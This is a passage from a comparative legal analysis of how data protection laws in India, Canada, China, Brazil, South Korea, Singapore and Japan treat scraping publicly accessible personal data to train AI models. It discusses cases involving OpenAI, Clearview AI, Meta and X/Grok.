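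Section 43 of the Information Technology Act, a separate rule on unauthorised access, already applies. Anyone who breaches it, including by copying data without permission, is liable to pay compensation. The permission must come from the computer's owner or the person in charge of it, so the woman's consent would not excuse unauthorised access.

Section 43A of the same statute, which covers careless handling of sensitive personal data, also remains in force until May 2027. It offers little protection against scraping because the 2011 rules made under it exclude information that is freely available in the public domain.

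From May 2027 the maximum penalty will depend on the duty that the developer breaches. One crore is ten million.

| Breach | Maximum penalty | How a scraper might commit it |
|---|---|---|
| Inadequate security | ₹250 crore | Leaving the dataset on an unprotected server |
| Failure to report a data breach | ₹200 crore | Keeping quiet after a theft |
| Breach of the rules on children | ₹200 crore | Copying a post about a child without a parent's consent |
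| Breach of the extra duties of a "significant" company | ₹150 crore | Skipping the yearly audit after the government designates it |
| Any other breach | ₹50 crore | Copying the friend's post with no legal basis |

The ₹250 crore that Prasada mentioned to Parliament when asked about scraping is the maximum penalty for poor security. The maximum for scraping an adult's data without consent is ₹50 crore. The Board can impose a penalty only if it finds the breach significant, and the money goes to the government, not to the woman.

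She may also find it hard to bring a case. Section 11 gives a right to a summary of one's data only to people who have previously consented to its processing, and the right to erasure has the same limit. Since nobody asked for her consent, she has neither right. She can complain to the Board, but only after going through the company's grievance procedure, which may take up to ninety days. The Board then has six months to finish an inquiry and can extend that by three months at a time. A complaint made on the first possible day could easily run into 2028.

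All this assumes a working Board, which is to have a chairperson and four members. Hindustan Times' *Six months on, Data Protection Board of India still without chairperson, members* (2026) quotes an unnamed official as saying that the appointments had not been finalised as of 14 November. By then, companies could apply to the Board to register as consent managers, but nobody was in post to decide on the applications. If the vacancies last beyond May 2027, they will do more harm, because section 39 bars civil courts from hearing any matter that the Board has power to decide.

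### The courts so far

No Indian court appears to have decided whether scraping personal data for AI training complies with data protection law. The country's best-known AI training case, *ANI v OpenAI*, is a copyright suit. The news agency Asian News International sued OpenAI in the Delhi High Court over the use of its articles to train ChatGPT and in the chatbot's answers. RawLaw's *ANI Media sought to stop OpenAI from training ChatGPT* lists the four issues that Justice Amit Bansal framed. Three concerned copyright, and the other was whether Indian courts had jurisdiction when OpenAI's servers were abroad.

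On 24 July 2026, the judge refused to order OpenAI to stop while the suit continues. Intepat's *ANI vs OpenAI Judgment* explains that OpenAI's temporary storage of the articles fell within ANI's right to control copying, but the judge provisionally accepted it as fair dealing, an exception to copyright. According to The Decoder's *Delhi High Court hands OpenAI a win*, ANI also failed to show that ChatGPT reproduced its articles word for word. The articles it submitted dated from after the models' training.

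A developer may still try to use the ruling in a privacy case, but the analogy is weak. CMS's *ANI Media Pvt Ltd v. OpenAI OpCo LLC* identifies the exception as section 52(1)(a)(i) of the Copyright Act, which covers private or personal use, "including research". The developer could argue that if training can fall under that provision, it can also be research under section 17(2)(b). However, the findings are provisional, the copyright provision is wider than research, and fair dealing does not depend on whether anyone uses the material to make decisions about a person. ANI was also protecting its articles, and the people named in them were not parties and might have quite different interests from ANI's.

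### The ministry's alternative to scraping

In October 2026, the government published a data-sharing plan called the Data Empowerment and Protection Architecture (DEPA) for AI training, and the IT ministry launched a handbook on it on 31 October. *India's DEPA Framework* (Abrar, 2026) reports that the plan would open up data now held inside hospitals, banks and public agencies. Ajay Kumar Sood, the government's principal scientific adviser, said that "the model travels to the data" (webindia123, *MeitY launches DEPA handbook to enable secure data sharing for AI training*, 2026).

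A startup might want to train a diagnostic model on a hospital's records. The two would sign an electronic contract, enforceable by software, that specifies which data the startup may use and for what purpose. Training would take place in a "confidential clean room", which iSPIRT's *DEPA-Training* defines as an isolated computing environment whose integrity can be verified cryptographically. Differential privacy would add calibrated random noise during training, so that including or excluding any one patient makes little difference to the result. The hospital would keep its records, the startup would receive the model, and a log would document the process.

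This could provide better data for a medical or credit model than anything on the open web, but not the ordinary writing that a general chatbot learns from. It is also at an early stage. iSPIRT, the technology foundation that helped develop the handbook, calls it a draft for discussion, and Abrar reports that pilots in finance and health are still being planned.

The handbook does not replace the Act's legal bases either. A hospital that collected records to treat patients would still need the patients' consent, or the research exemption, before letting a startup train on those records. The exemption seems more likely to apply here than to web scraping, because the contract can limit the data and prohibit decisions about individual patients.

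iSPIRT's *DEPA is India’s structural response to AI’s prevailing political economy* accepts that consent remains necessary where the law requires it, but argues against relying on consent alone. Its main example is a Canadian stroke registry that had to ask each patient. Of those who agreed, 6.9% died in hospital, against 21.7% of those who had not consented, so the registry gave a badly distorted picture of stroke. That is good evidence that asking can bias medical data, since the sickest patients are often the hardest to ask. It is weaker evidence about web text, where a developer usually cannot ask anyone in the first place. Critics of the handbook object that it serves institutions and model builders and overlooks the people in the records. iSPIRT's answer is that people could form "data collaboratives" and bargain together over the terms on which developers train.

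## Canada's closed list of public sources

Canada's federal private-sector law, the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act (PIPEDA), also centres on consent, but its exemption for public data is much narrower than that in India's Act. A company does not need a person's consent if her information is "publicly available", and a regulation lists the sources that count. Unlike India's exclusion, this exemption removes only the need for consent, so the duties of security, accuracy and access still apply.

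It also leaves in place section 5(3), which requires a company's purpose to be one that a reasonable person would find appropriate, even if the company has consent.

Alberta, British Columbia and Quebec have their own private-sector privacy laws, which largely replace the federal one inside those provinces. Alberta and British Columbia also use lists of public sources.

### Five kinds of source

The Government of Canada's *Regulations Specifying Publicly Available Information* (2000) date from before social networks existed. They name five sources:

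- a public telephone directory, for subscribers who could have refused to appear in it;
- a professional or business directory, listing or notice;
- a registry that a statute created and that the public has a legal right to consult;
- a court or tribunal record that is open to the public;
- a publication, such as a magazine, book or newspaper, in print or electronic form, if the person provided the information herself.

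For business directories, registries and court records, the regulation also requires that a company's use of the information relate directly to the reason it appears there. A builder can find an engineer in a trade directory and call her about a job. A developer that copies the same entry to train a chatbot fails this condition, because the training is not directly related to why she is listed.

Social media posts fit none of the first four entries, so a developer has to argue that a public profile is an electronic publication. Canada's privacy commissioners reject this argument. They distinguish information that is "publicly available", the legal term, from information that is merely accessible to the public. They also note that users can edit or delete their profiles but not the copies that scrapers take. The list's structure supports the commissioners, since its conditions for directories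 and registries would serve little purpose if every open web page already counted as a publication.

The list probably exempts none of the five items about one woman for AI training. She provided the blog post (a), but the commissioners' narrow reading of "publication" excludes most personal blogs. The friend's post (b) is excluded for the same reason, and also because the woman did not provide it. The post behind a login (d) is not open to the public. The forum remark about her illness (e) is no more a publication than the blog is, and because it is sensitive, a company would generally need her express consent.

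The court record (c) is on the list but has to meet the purpose condition. In *A.T. v. Globe24h.com* (2017), the Federal Court considered a Romanian website that republished Canadian court and tribunal decisions, let search engines index them by name, and charged people for quick removal. The court held that these uses were unrelated to the reason tribunals publish decisions, which is to keep justice open to scrutiny. A developer training a legal research tool could argue that it serves that purpose, but the argument would be much harder to make for a general chatbot.

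### Clearview AI and the 2021 finding

The main court test of the list has involved Clearview AI, an American company that copied billions of photographs from social media and other websites. Its software turns each face into a numerical template, so police can upload a stranger's picture and find others of the same person.

The federal commissioner and those of the three provinces began a joint investigation in February 2020, according to the law firm Torys (2025). A year later, they reported that Clearview had broken the law in two ways. First, it had no consent, and the exemption did not apply because social media was not on the lists. Second, its purpose was inappropriate because it subjected millions of people suspected of nothing to mass identification by a private company.

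Clearview rejected the findings. The federal commissioner could not enforce them alone because PIPEDA lets him make recommendations but not orders, according to a law firm's article on Mondaq. The provincial commissioners can issue orders, and in December 2021 they ordered Clearview to stop offering its service in their provinces, stop collecting residents' facial data and delete the data it had already collected. Clearview challenged the orders in court in all three provinces. The Ontario Bar Association found decisions on the merits in British Columbia and Alberta but not in Quebec.

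### British Columbia upholds the order

The Supreme Court of British Columbia ruled against Clearview in December 2024. The judge accepted the commissioner's view that social media profiles are not a listed source and that Clearview had no reasonable purpose. On questions like these, a Canadian court asks whether the regulator's decision was reasonable, which is an easier test for the regulator to meet than whether it was correct.

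Clearview also said that it could not carry out the order. But it had offered measures to protect people in Illinois, which has a strict law on biometric data, to a court there. According to Biometric Update, the judge concluded that the commissioner could reject Clearview's "bald assertion" that it could not do the same in British Columbia.

Clearview lost again in the Court of Appeal for British Columbia's *Clearview AI Inc. v. British Columbia (Information and Privacy Commissioner)* (2026). Osler, another law firm, sets out its three grounds of appeal:

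1. The province had no constitutional power to apply its law to Clearview. The court disagreed because the company's online business had a real and substantial connection to British Columbia, even after it stopped marketing there.
2. The commissioner had been unreasonable about the list and about Clearview's purpose. The court upheld both findings.
3. The order was unnecessary, unenforceable or too broad. The court left it standing. As Carters' *B.C. Court of Appeal Upholds Privacy Order Against Clearview AI* (2026) notes, it requires best efforts to stop collecting and to delete, so Clearview does not have to find every last face.

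Clearview did not argue on appeal that the list restricts free expression, so the ruling does not settle that question. In April 2026 the company asked the Supreme Court of Canada for permission to appeal. The docket for *Clearview AI Inc. v. Information and Privacy Commissioner for British Columbia* (2026) showed no decision as of early June.

### Alberta finds the list unconstitutional

Clearview made the free-expression argument in Alberta. On 8 May 2025, Justice Colin Feasby of the Court of King's Bench accepted it but still upheld the order.

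The judge held that Alberta's law applied because Clearview had chosen to do business in the province and had collected Albertans' data. The province's regulation exempts publications "including, but not limited to, a magazine, book or newspaper", and Clearview said that this covered anything on the open web. According to the law firm McCarthy Tétrault, the judge found the commissioner's narrower reading reasonable because privacy has quasi-constitutional status in Canada and because courts often limit a general word to things of the same kind as the examples beside it. Magazines, books and newspapers, unlike a Facebook page, generally have editors and buyers.

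The commissioner won on that point, which created the constitutional problem. Section 2(b) of the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms protects activity that conveys meaning. A bot copying pages conveys nothing by itself, but the law firm Dentons notes that the Charter may protect scraping when it is part of a process that conveys meaning, such as producing search results. A rule that requires consent for such scraping therefore limits expression.

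A government can justify such a limit if it has an important aim and restricts the right no more than it needs to. Protecting privacy was an important enough aim, but the judge saw no justification for applying the rule to ordinary search engines as well as to Clearview. He reasoned that people who post without using privacy settings expect search engines to index their posts, and sometimes post for that reason.

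The judge concluded that three sections of Alberta's Act, which Sookman (2025) identifies as 12, 17 and 20, infringed the Charter without justification. He struck the words about magazines, books and newspapers from the regulation so that "publication" could have its ordinary meaning of something a person has intentionally made public.

This did not help Clearview, because Alberta's law separately requires a reasonable purpose, and the judge saw no reason to overturn the commissioner's finding that Clearview had none. The Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Alberta's *Judicial Reviews* (2021), a page on the case, lists an appeal for 9 October 2026. No appeal judgment appears to have followed by early December.

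If the ruling stands, a developer in Alberta can probably use the woman's blog post and her forum remark without consent, as long as its purpose is reasonable. The developer still cannot use the friend's post, because the regulation also requires that it be reasonable to assume the person provided the information herself.

The ruling does not bind the federal commissioner, but a second article on Mondaq calls the ruling "pretty strong support" for the view that PIPEDA's exemption is also unconstitutional. The federal list uses the same three examples as Alberta's, so the same argument readily applies. However, the federal government has a defence that Alberta lacked, because PIPEDA has a looser idea of consent. The commissioner relied on that looser idea in the OpenAI case.

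### OpenAI

The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada opened an investigation of OpenAI in April 2023, after someone complained that the company had used their information without consent. Three provincial privacy offices joined the next month. The report, *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026), came out on 6 May. It covers GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI had retired by then.

OpenAI argued that Canadian law did not apply to anything it did before launching ChatGPT in November 2022, when it had no staff or business in Canada. The offices replied that the company had built ChatGPT partly from Canadians' data and still kept the datasets.

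The offices accepted that developing a chatbot is an appropriate purpose, but found that the way OpenAI gathered its data was not appropriate. More than 99% of the text for the first stage of training came from publicly accessible pages. OpenAI removed a few categories, such as adult and pirated material, but kept social media, forums and websites for children. The offices concluded that the data must have included medical details, religious and political beliefs, and information about children. OpenAI would not let the investigators examine its systems, so they could not test its filters.

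OpenAI relied on implied consent, which a company infers from the circumstances. It pointed to the benefits of AI, the impossibility of contacting everyone, its public privacy policy, and the fact that it was not building profiles of anyone. It also cited the Alberta ruling to show that people expect others to crawl what they post openly. Scassa, a law professor, had predicted this in 2025 in *New Clearview AI Decision has Implications for OpenAI Investigation*.

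The offices rejected the argument for these models. A company generally needs express consent for sensitive information. People may have expected search engines, but someone who wrote a forum post in 2010 could not have expected ChatGPT. People do not opt out of training they do not know about, and by the time they read OpenAI's privacy policy, the company already has their data. They may not know that information others posted about them exists. The offices added that the list of public sources would not have helped OpenAI, which had not relied on it for the web at large.

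OpenAI then described a new tool that masks names, phone numbers and other identifiers of private individuals before training. The tool found 98–99% of the personal information in a public benchmark and wrongly flagged 3–6% of text. OpenAI had first tuned it on a small part of that benchmark, so it may do worse on the open web. OpenAI said it had used the tool throughout the training of its current models. It also agreed to publish and promote a blog post to tell Canadians what it trains on.

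This satisfied the federal commissioner, who declared the complaint "conditionally resolved". He decided that OpenAI may rely on implied consent for future models as long as it keeps the privacy risk low. He reasoned that by 2026 more people had used chatbots and had some idea of how companies train them.

This stretches the meaning of "consent". Knowing that companies scrape the web is different from agreeing to it, and if awareness is enough, every company that scrapes makes it easier for the next one to claim consent. The commissioner also conceded that future datasets would still contain some private individuals' data, including old posts and posts by third parties. A person who has never seen a friend's post about them cannot have agreed to its use, even by implication. In effect, the commissioner weighed the company's needs against the remaining risk to people, much as a European regulator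 would under legitimate interest, a ground that PIPEDA does not contain.

The commissioners of Alberta and British Columbia could not reach the same conclusion as the federal commissioner, because their statutes specify when consent can be implied. In British Columbia, the purpose must be obvious and the person must voluntarily give the information to the organisation for that purpose. Otherwise, the organisation must notify the person and give them a chance to refuse. Alberta's rules are similar. OpenAI had met neither set of conditions, and better filters could not make up for that. Both offices declared the consent complaint unresolved. They declined to rule on newer models, but it is hard to see how any organisation that scrapes personal data could meet these tests.

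OpenAI made a separate argument under Quebec's law, which excludes journalistic, historical and genealogical material that serves to inform the public. It said that its training data generally fell within this exclusion. Quebec's commission accepted that some licensed news datasets might qualify, but refused to extend the exclusion to everything on the web or to treat a chatbot's answers as journalism.

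### X and Grok

In February 2025 the federal commissioner opened an investigation into whether the social network X had lawfully used Canadians' data to train AI. The investigation could show whether a platform may rely on its terms of service to train on its users' posts. The commissioner does not appear to have published any findings on training yet.

In late December 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by X's sister company xAI, gained a button for editing pictures on X, and users began turning photographs of real people into sexual images. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million such images in eleven days, more than 23,000 of them showing children. The commissioner widened his investigation of X in January 2026, according to his office's *Privacy Commissioner of Canada expands investigation into social media platform X* (2026).

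The privacy commissioner published his findings on the images in June, in *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, 2026). The companies argued that users decided what to generate and were responsible for it. The commissioner held the companies accountable because they had built the tool and offered it commercially. He found that they lacked the express consent they needed from the people shown, and that making such images was an inappropriate purpose regardless of consent.

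The Privacy Commissioner recommended that the companies suspend the image generator until they could prove that their safeguards worked. The companies refused, but promised yearly outside audits, regular monitoring and a formal process for identifying privacy risks in new products. The Commissioner left the complaint unresolved because they had not shown that the new safeguards were effective.

The commissioner reasoned that the companies' difficulty in checking consent did not excuse them, particularly since their own product design had caused it. This matters for scraping because a developer that chooses to crawl the whole web also creates its own difficulty. He had been more forgiving of OpenAI a month earlier, perhaps because he thought the remaining harm was much smaller.

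### Does the list forbid search?

Taken literally, Canada's closed list of public sources comes close to prohibiting search engines. When a woman's friend posts about her, a search engine copies the post, stores it, and shows it to anyone who types her name. The post is not on the list, and she did not provide it. The Federal Court of Appeal held in a 2023 case about Google that PIPEDA applies to search. Yet the privacy commissioners have not asked search engines to get consent from everyone they index.

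Implied consent can explain this at the federal level, because the commissioners in the OpenAI case accepted that people may have come to expect search engines to index the web. But Google would seem to fail the same provincial tests that OpenAI failed, because the woman did not give the friend's post to Google for any purpose. Justice Feasby's concern about search was therefore well founded, and the Alberta and British Columbia commissioners' reasoning on OpenAI has since strengthened it.

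His remedy only partly meets the concern. It exempts what people publish about themselves, but search engines are no better than AI developers at separating that material from what people's friends publish about them.

The list also did less to protect people from Clearview than one might expect. When the judge widened it in Alberta, the order against Clearview was upheld on the purpose requirement alone. The finding that OpenAI collected too much rests on the same kind of requirement. The list matters most when a company's purpose is acceptable but the woman would still object, as she might if a useful chatbot learned from gossip about her. In that case a consent rule gives her a say that a purpose test does not, at least on paper. However, search engines cannot follow the consent rule, and regulators do not fully enforce it.

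A federal reform bill, C-27, would have kept a list of public sources but added an exception for legitimate interests that outweigh the harm to the individual. It lapsed in January 2025, when the government ended the parliamentary session. After the Grok findings, federal Privacy Commissioner Philippe Dufresne again asked for the power to issue orders and for financial penalties, in a news release from his office. With those powers he could have ordered X and xAI to suspend the image generator, but he would still have been applying a list of public sources from 2000.

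## Public data limited by purpose or context: China, Brazil, South Korea, Singapore and Japan

China, Brazil, South Korea and Singapore cover a wider range of public pages than India or Canada, but limit what a company may do with the data. India's exclusion depends mainly on who made the data public, and Canada's exemption depends on the kind of source. Japan has little need for a special rule on public data, because a company there can collect most personal information without consent if it announces what it will use the information for. In all five countries, public data is still subject to some legal duties, such as security.

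The differences are clearest for item (a), the woman's own blog post about her new job, and item (b), the friend's public post that names her.

### China: a reasonable scope, unless she refuses

The *Personal Information Protection Law of the People's Republic of China* (trans. Creemers and Webster, 2021) took effect in November 2021. Article 13 allows a company to handle personal information with consent or on one of six other grounds, which do not include legitimate interest. One of the six covers information "disclosed by persons themselves or otherwise already lawfully disclosed", which a company may handle "within a reasonable scope". Under Article 27, the company may not rely on this ground if the person "clearly refuses", and it needs her consent if the handling has a "major influence" on her rights and interests.

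The law does not define a reasonable scope. Earlier drafts tied the use of public information to the purpose for which someone had disclosed it, but the legislature dropped that wording from the final text. A developer can therefore argue that training need not match the woman's reason for blogging. But Article 6 limits collection to the smallest scope that achieves the purpose and requires the method with the least influence on people's rights, which makes an unlimited crawl hard to defend.

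The blog post (a) fits Article 27 fairly well. The woman disclosed it herself, and a chatbot that learns grammar from it affects her very little. If the same developer sold a tool that compiled reports on job applicants, the tool could have a major influence on her, and the developer would then need her consent.

The friend's post (b) can also qualify if the friend disclosed the information lawfully. News about a new job probably qualifies. A post exposing an affair may violate the woman's right to privacy under China's Civil Code, and if it does, a company that copies it cannot rely on lawful disclosure. China thus lets developers use much of the writing about other people that India's exclusion does not cover, but a crawler cannot separate lawful disclosures from unlawful ones.

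The right to refuse is hard to use in practice, because the woman has to know who holds her data. Article 17 requires a company to notify people before handling their information, but the company can do so through published rules, which few bloggers will read. She could instead state on her blog that nobody may use it for AI. Article 27 does not specify to whom a person must address a refusal, so a public notice arguably counts, at least for the page it appears on.

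Before the law took effect, two courts disagreed about whether a person could refuse the reuse of public data. In each case, much like item (c), a company had republished a court judgment naming a private individual. A Suzhou court held that the company should have taken the judgment down once the man named in it asked. A Beijing court sided with the company, giving more weight to the public's interest in judgments. Article 27 favours the Suzhou result because its permission to use public data doesn't apply when the person has clearly refused.

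China's rules for generative AI keep these limits. The Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require developers to use training data from lawful sources and to have consent or another legal basis for using personal information. PAI Platform's *China Personal Information Protection Law* likewise describes the country's AI rules as referring back to the general statute. Under TC260-003, a technical standard from 2024, developers should not collect pages that a robots.txt file closes to crawlers, or personal information that someone has refused to let them collect. If a developer followed the standard, the woman's notice on her blog would have some effect.

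Under China's Network Data Security Management Regulations, in force since January 2025, a company whose automated tools unavoidably collect unnecessary personal information, or collect personal information without the required consent, must delete or anonymise it. If that is technically difficult, the company must stop doing anything with the information except storing and securing it. This seems a realistic approach to crawling, but it strictly limits later use. A developer that cannot clean its dataset may keep it but may not train on the part it was not entitled to use.

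No Chinese authority appears to have published a penalty for training a model on scraped personal data. In 2025, however, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the main regulator, ran a campaign whose targets included poor control of training data.

### Brazil: the reason the data was public

Brazil's General Data Protection Law (LGPD) treats the two posts differently. In the English version of Article 7 on lgpd-brazil.info, paragraph 4 waives the consent requirement for data "made manifestly public by the data subject". Paragraph 3 covers any publicly accessible personal data, whoever published it, and requires a company to consider "the purpose, good faith and public interest that justified its availability". A paragraph added in 2019 permits use for new purposes if they are legitimate and specific and the company respects the person's rights.

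The developer does not need consent to use the blog post (a). It is less clear whether it needs another legal basis, because paragraph 4 waives consent without saying whether another basis must replace it. A careful developer would also rely on legitimate interest, which Article 7 allows unless the person's fundamental rights prevail. For the friend's post (b), the developer needs its own legal basis because the woman did not make the data public herself, and it must take into account why the friend posted.

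A person who posts congratulations to a friend wants other friends to see them. Training a chatbot is unrelated to that purpose, but paragraph 3 only requires the company to *consider* the original purpose and doesn't forbid others. The public interest and good faith criteria would help a developer that removed names and limited its sources more than one that collected everything.

The main test came in 2024, when Meta changed its privacy policy to allow it to train generative AI on public posts from its platforms. On 2 July, Brazil's data protection authority, the ANPD, ordered Meta to suspend the change. According to the Forum on Information and Democracy's *Data protection authorities and AI* (2024), the ANPD considered that Meta had no valid legitimate interest, particularly because the posts included sensitive data, and that the processing violated the purpose and necessity principles.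 The ANPD also objected to unclear information, obstacles to opting out, and the use of children's data without proper safeguards.

Its reasoning about purpose was similar to paragraph 3. It noted that people had generally posted to keep in touch with friends, their community or businesses they liked, often years before Meta announced the new policy, and did not necessarily expect their posts to be used to train AI.

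According to the law firm Campos Thomaz (2024), the order covered all Meta products and extended to people who did not use them, with a fine of R$50,000 for each day of non-compliance. The woman in item (b) is one of these non-users if she has no account and her friend posts on Instagram. *AI and Personal Data*, by the law firm Azevedo Sette, reports that the authority saw an especially large information gap for non-users, because Meta described the benefits of generative AI only vaguely and did not adequately explain how it used personal data.

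Meta asked the ANPD to reconsider. The authority refused on 10 July but gave the company five more working days to prove that it had stopped, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Upheld preventive measures in ANPD investigation into Meta's privacy policy*. Meta also switched off its generative AI tools in Brazil that month.

The suspension lasted until 30 August, when the authority approved a compliance plan. Digital Policy Alert's *Announced suspension of preventive measures and approval of compliance plan* says that Meta would notify Facebook and Instagram users about the training, explain it more precisely in its privacy notice and banners, and tell people about their right to object. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Following data protection authority's demand, Meta will inform users* reports that the notices went out by email and in the apps, and that users could refuse. Meta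 also agreed to offer non-users a way to object and to exclude under-18s' accounts from the training while the authority's case continued.

The outcome does not fit the original reasoning very well. If people who posted holiday pictures in 2012 could not have expected AI training, notifying them in 2024 does not change why they posted. Future of Privacy Forum's *Processing of Personal Data for AI Training in Brazil* identifies legitimate interest, paired with an accessible opt-out, as a central theme of the case. In practice, the authority accepted a chance to opt out in place of compatibility between the purpose of posting and the purpose of training.

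Meta's opt-out let users refuse without showing that the company had broken the law, which Article 18 of the LGPD requires of anyone objecting to processing that does not rest on consent. A scraper would struggle to offer the same terms, because it has no ready way to notify the friend, let alone the woman she wrote about.

### South Korea: from implied consent to legitimate interest

In August 2016, South Korea's Supreme Court decided a dispute between a law professor and Lawnb, a company that ran a database of legal professionals (case 2014Da235080). Lawnb had collected the professor's photograph, education and career history from public pages, including his university department's website, and supplied them to paying users without his consent.

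The court sided with Lawnb. It held that a person who makes information public, directly or through someone else, has already consented to some handling of it, and that a company needs no separate consent for uses that, viewed objectively, fall within that consent. To decide how far the consent extends, a court considers the nature of the information, how and to whom the person disclosed it, and the apparent purpose of the disclosure. It then checks whether the company's use changes the audience and whether that use is substantially related to the original purpose. Lawnb's profit motive was not decisive. The professor taught at a public university, and the database served much the same purpose as the department's page, which was to tell people about his professional background.

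A recruitment site that listed the woman's new job from her blog post (a) would resemble Lawnb. A chatbot developer, however, has no interest in her job as such, and few observers would read her announcement as agreement to language-model training, particularly if she wrote it before such models existed. Agreement is even harder to infer from the friend's post (b). The professor meaningfully disclosed his details "through" his university, but the friend posted the woman's without asking her.

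In July 2024 South Korea's regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, published a guide to using public personal data for AI. It relies on a different legal ground, legitimate interest, which lets a company handle data without consent under Article 15(1)(6) of the Personal Information Protection Act. The company must have a legitimate purpose, the data must be necessary for it, and the company's interest must be clearly superior to the person's rights. That last condition is stricter on its face than the European version, which bars a company from using this ground only if the person's interests override its own.

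The guide makes up for this by giving developers a lot of credit for safeguards. A developer can check where its data comes from, delete or mask identifiers such as resident registration numbers, filter the model's answers, and describe its sources in its privacy policy. The commission does not require every measure in every case, because some reduce a model's performance and techniques change quickly. This approach treats (a) and (b) similarly, since legitimate interest does not depend on who published the data, though the friend's gossip would still count more against the developer than the woman's own news.

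This is guidance, not a ruling, so a court could accept the ground but still hold that an unlimited crawl is unnecessary, or that a company's interest in building a better chatbot is not "clearly" superior to the rights of the people whose data it uses. Still, relying on this ground is more honest than relying on implied consent, because the company acknowledges that nobody agreed and has to justify its use of the data.

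In March 2024 the regulator also reported on its examination of several providers of large language models, including OpenAI, Google and Meta. It found that they did not always do enough to remove important identifiers from public training data, and recommended improvements. It also arranged to give developers lists of web addresses where a government agency had detected exposed personal information, so that they could leave those pages out. This takes little effort and catches leaks that a developer might never recognise.

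In an earlier case, in 2021, the commission fined Scatter Lab, which had trained its chatbot, Lee Luda, on private messages that people had submitted to the company's relationship-advice apps. The users had accepted a policy mentioning "new service development" when they logged in, but the commission held that this did not mean they expected their conversations to be used to train a chatbot. Although the messages were not public, the commission considered what users would expect, as the Supreme Court did in the case about the professor's profile.

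A second guide, from August 2025, covers generative AI more generally, from the choice of purpose through training to deployment. It keeps legitimate interest as the legal basis for using public web data. A company that wants to use its own users' data must separately consider why it first collected that data.

Members of the National Assembly also proposed amendments in 2025 that would let companies develop AI with personal data they had lawfully collected for another purpose, subject to the commission's approval and extra safeguards. The amendments would do little for scrapers, whose original collection may not have been lawful, and would mainly help organizations with their own records, such as hospitals and banks.

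### Singapore: public data for any reasonable purpose

Singapore's Personal Data Protection Act 2012 waives consent for personal data that is "generally available to the public", even if someone else published it. Items (a) and (b) therefore qualify if anyone can open the pages. Under the regulator's general guidelines, a page can count as public despite some restrictions on access, so the post behind a login (d) might also qualify if anyone can open an account.

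The guidelines also settle whether a company may keep using deleted posts, which India's Act leaves open. If the data was publicly available when the company collected it, the company may keep using it without consent after the page disappears. The woman who deletes her blog post a year later therefore does not stop a company that already collected it from using it. The regulator reasoned that companies could not be expected to check constantly whether every page was still up.

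Even where a company needs no consent, section 18 allows it to use personal data only for purposes that "a reasonable person would consider appropriate in the circumstances". This resembles the Canadian purpose test. Compiling the woman's posts to help a stalker would fail the test. Training a general chatbot would probably pass, at least if the developer took some care with what the model repeats, though no published decision appears to settle this.

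The regulator's *Advisory Guidelines on Use of Personal Data in AI Recommendation and Decision Systems*, issued in March 2024, focus on companies that already hold data. For example, a shop may use its customers' purchase records to improve a recommendation system under the Act's business improvement exception if it could not reasonably do so with anonymous data and a reasonable person would find the use appropriate. A separate research exception requires a clear public benefit. Neither exception adds much for scrapers, which can already rely on the broader exception for public data.

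The woman cannot use the right to withdraw consent, because the developer never relied on hers. She can ask what data the developer holds about her and request corrections. The developer must also stop keeping her data in identifiable form once it no longer has a legal or business reason to, but Singapore does not give her a general right to have it erased. Singapore's law is the easiest of the five for a scraper to satisfy, although India's exclusion goes further for the data it covers.

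### Japan: an announced purpose, and a list of publishers for sensitive data

Japan reaches a similar result for items (a) and (b) without any special rule. A&O Shearman's *Amendments to the Act on the Protection of Personal Information promulgated* (2026) explains that a company generally does not need consent to collect and use personal information if it specifies its purpose and notifies the person. Article 21 of the *Act on the Protection of Personal Information* (Japanese Law Translation, 2003) accepts a public announcement in place of individual notice. A developer can therefore state on a public web page that it collects web text to train language models, and then copy both the blog post and the friend's post.

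Article 18 of this Act requires a company to get consent before using personal information beyond the purpose the company itself specified, so a shop that collected addresses for deliveries cannot simply start training AI on them. A scraper that announces AI training as its purpose from the start does not need consent under this article. Unlike in Brazil, the woman's reason for blogging does not matter. However, the Act forbids collecting information by "deception or other wrongful means" and using it in ways that could encourage unlawful or unjust acts.

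Article 20(2), however, prohibits collecting sensitive information without consent, subject to a list of exceptions. Sensitive information includes race, creed, medical history and criminal record. One exception covers information "open to the public by a person identifiable by that information", or by a public body, an academic institution, the press or certain others. A developer may therefore collect the woman's forum remark about her own illness (e) without consent. If the friend's post (b) mentioned the illness, this exception would not cover it, because friends are not among the listed sources. Legal 500's *Proposed Amendments to the Act on the Protection of Personal Information (APPI)* describes this restriction as one of two issues that had troubled AI developers. The other was whether an AI provider counts as a contractor for the company that sends it data.

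The regulator, which has the same English name as South Korea's, had to deal with the problem in June 2023. It issued a formal warning to OpenAI that Atsumi & Sakai's *The first administrative guidance to generative AI platform* (2023) calls its first guidance to a generative AI platform. The text is in 個人情報保護委員会's *生成 AI サービスの利用に関する注意喚起等について* (2023), the commission's Japanese release. OpenAI was not to obtain sensitive information without consent unless an exception applied. When collecting training data, it was to:

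1. take the steps needed to keep sensitive information out;
2. reduce whatever got in, as soon as possible after collection;
3. delete or de-identify any that it still found, before turning the material into a training dataset;
4. stop collecting sensitive information from particular sites or third parties if the person concerned or the commission asked, unless it had a good reason to refuse.

OpenAI also had to explain its purposes in Japanese to users and non-users. The release records no finding of a breach and no fine.

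Steps 2 and 3 are much more lenient than Article 20(2), which prohibits acquiring the information at all. The commission said that it was balancing people's rights against benefits such as innovation and productivity. Step 4 gave individuals a way to keep a scraper away from a particular site, which the Act does not clearly provide.

Parliament has since replaced the underlying rule through Act No. 56 of 2026, which passed on 10 July and was promulgated a week later, but the new rule is not yet in force. 渡邉 (2026), in *令和８年改正個人情報保護法の公布のご報告*, a law firm's Japanese commentary, explains the new exception for "statistics creation", which the government has confirmed can include AI development. The term covers analysing a large body of information to produce information about its trends or characteristics. The result must not be information about individuals, and the regulator's rules must list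 the activity as posing little risk to people's rights.

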